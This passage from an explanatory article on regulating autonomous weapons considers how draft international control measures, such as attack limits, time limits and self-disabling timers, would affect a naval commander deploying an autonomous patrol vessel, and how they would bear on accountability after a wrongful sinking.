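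The delay could also make restrictions less effective. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals may increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A prohibition would make it harder for states to justify selling purpose-built weapons to gangs, though it would not stop every gang from converting a commercial drone.

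### What would change for a commander

Suppose states adopted the September elements unchanged, as a non-binding text that kept the December control measures apart from the reported deletions. Nothing would immediately change for a commander about to send the patrol vessel out for 72 hours to attack one class of missile boat, because she takes orders from her navy, not from an expert group in Geneva. Any change would have to come through her government's own rules.

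If her government put the measures into its orders, she would set an area, a time limit, a type of target and a maximum number of attacks. The maximum would be the most useful addition, because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended but doesn't require a limit on how many targets it engages. If an update had made the vessel mistake ferries for missile boats, it could keep sinking ferries for the rest of the 72 hours. A limit of two attacks would make it stop after the second and wait for someone to authorise more.

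The vessel could still operate after losing its radio link. The December draft allows a weapon to disable itself instead of requiring that people can switch it off, so a timer that shut down the vessel's weapons after 72 hours might be enough. That is more lenient than China's condition that an acceptable weapon must be one people can always suspend, and more realistic for a vessel whose link an enemy may jam. But if the software started attacking the wrong boats in the first hour, the timer might not stop it for nearly three days.

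After a wrongful sinking, the text would help an investigator more than a prosecutor. The investigator could compare the commander's orders with a list of precautions that 128 states had accepted, and ask why the orders omitted one. A government could reply that the list creates no new legal standard, as Turkey has already said. The text would not make recklessness a war crime where it is not one now, or determine whether the commander, the tester or the official who released the update was most at fault.

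Commanders who rely on decision-support software would gain even less from the text. It would not have applied to the strike on the school at Minab, because officers approved the target and the missiles flew to their assigned location.
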